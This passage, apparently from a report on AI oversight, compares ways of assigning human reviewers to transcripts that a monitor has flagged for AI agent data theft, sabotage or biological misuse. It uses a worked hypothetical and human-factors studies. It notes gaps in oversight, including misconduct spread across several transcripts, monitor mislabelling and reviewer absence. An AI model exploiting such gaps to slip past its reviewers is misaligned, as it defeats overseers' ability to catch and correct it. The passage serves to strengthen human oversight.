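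In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo let pairs decide how to divide the work. People used robots to search for explosives, either alone or with a partner, and partners shared all the robots. The harder version had six robots for finding bombs and eight for finding mines. Pairs found about 30 mines in 20 minutes, barely more than the 28 that one person found alone. The second person mainly reduced the strain. People in pairs answered 42% more of the questions the researchers sent during the task, and reported less mental effort.

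Many pairs chose to specialize, with one partner taking the mines and the other the bombs. Pairs who specialized more in mines found more of them, with a correlation of 0.89, but there was no such link for bombs. The correlation is weaker evidence for specializing than it looks, because Whetten and colleagues measured specialization as the difference between the numbers of mine-clearing robots that the two partners used. A pair that hardly used those robots would automatically score low and also find few mines. The researchers also didn't tell any pairs to specialize, so better pairs may have been quicker to see the advantage.

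### Four reviewers and twelve systems

This hypothetical example shows how these choices affect number, diversity and volume. Four reviewers cover twelve AI systems, each of which produces 40 flagged transcripts a day, for a total of 480. For each system, half of the transcripts concern possible data theft, a quarter sabotage and a quarter biological misuse. Each reviewer has six hours a day for review.

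The team could assign three systems to each reviewer, assign reviewers by subject, with two on data theft and one on each of the others, or have everyone take the next transcript from a common queue. The table gives the diversity score D twice, once counting each system as its own kind and once counting subjects.

| | By system | By subject | Common queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts per reviewer per day | 120 | 120 | 120 |
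| Time per transcript | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Systems per reviewer | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Diversity of systems | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Diversity of subjects | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Heaviest load if one system's output triples | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Heaviest load if biology transcripts rise by 80 | 140 | 200 | 140 |

On a normal day, volume is the same under every arrangement, so workload alone gives no reason to prefer one. When one person's load rises to 200 transcripts, the time for each falls to 1 minute 48 seconds. The common queue reduces this effect by spreading any surge over four people, who then have about 2 minutes 34 seconds per transcript. The last row assumes that the extra biology transcripts come equally from all twelve systems.

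The common queue's weak point is that nobody follows a system closely. Suppose an agent's misconduct is visible only to someone who reads five particular transcripts together. If the queue hands out transcripts at random, the chance that one reviewer gets all five is 1 in 256. A reviewer who owns that system would get all five, as would the sabotage specialist if the monitor had labeled them all as possible sabotage.

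Assigning transcripts by subject depends heavily on the monitor's labels. If the monitor labels an act of sabotage as data theft, the transcript goes to a reviewer who is looking for data theft. Sickness is also a serious problem, because the team has only one specialist in sabotage and one in biology. With a common queue, if one reviewer were out sick, the other three would read 160 transcripts each.

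Reviewers who own systems have to look for all three kinds of fault, and people in Menneer and colleagues' experiments did worse when searching for even two kinds of target at once. Owners may also miss a pattern that appears only occasionally in each of several colleagues' systems. The audit evidence suggests giving each reviewer similar systems, so that nobody has one that is unlike all their others.

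Assigning reviewers by subject catches more faults than assigning them by system if knowing the subject helps more than knowing the system. If each reviewer catches 80% of faults in their own subject and 60% in the others, and faults are equally common in all three subjects' transcripts, assigning by subject catches 80% overall. Assigning by system catches about 67%, before counting any gain from knowing the system well. That gain would have to be about 13 percentage points to make up the difference, and nobody has measured it for AI agents.

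The team could also combine the arrangements, with each reviewer owning three similar systems and a subject specialist giving the riskiest tenth of all transcripts a second reading. This would add 48 readings a day, giving each reviewer an average of 132 transcripts and about 2 minutes 44 seconds for each. Like the Swedish trial, this arrangement would use the monitor to choose what gets a second reader, and a person would still read every flagged transcript.
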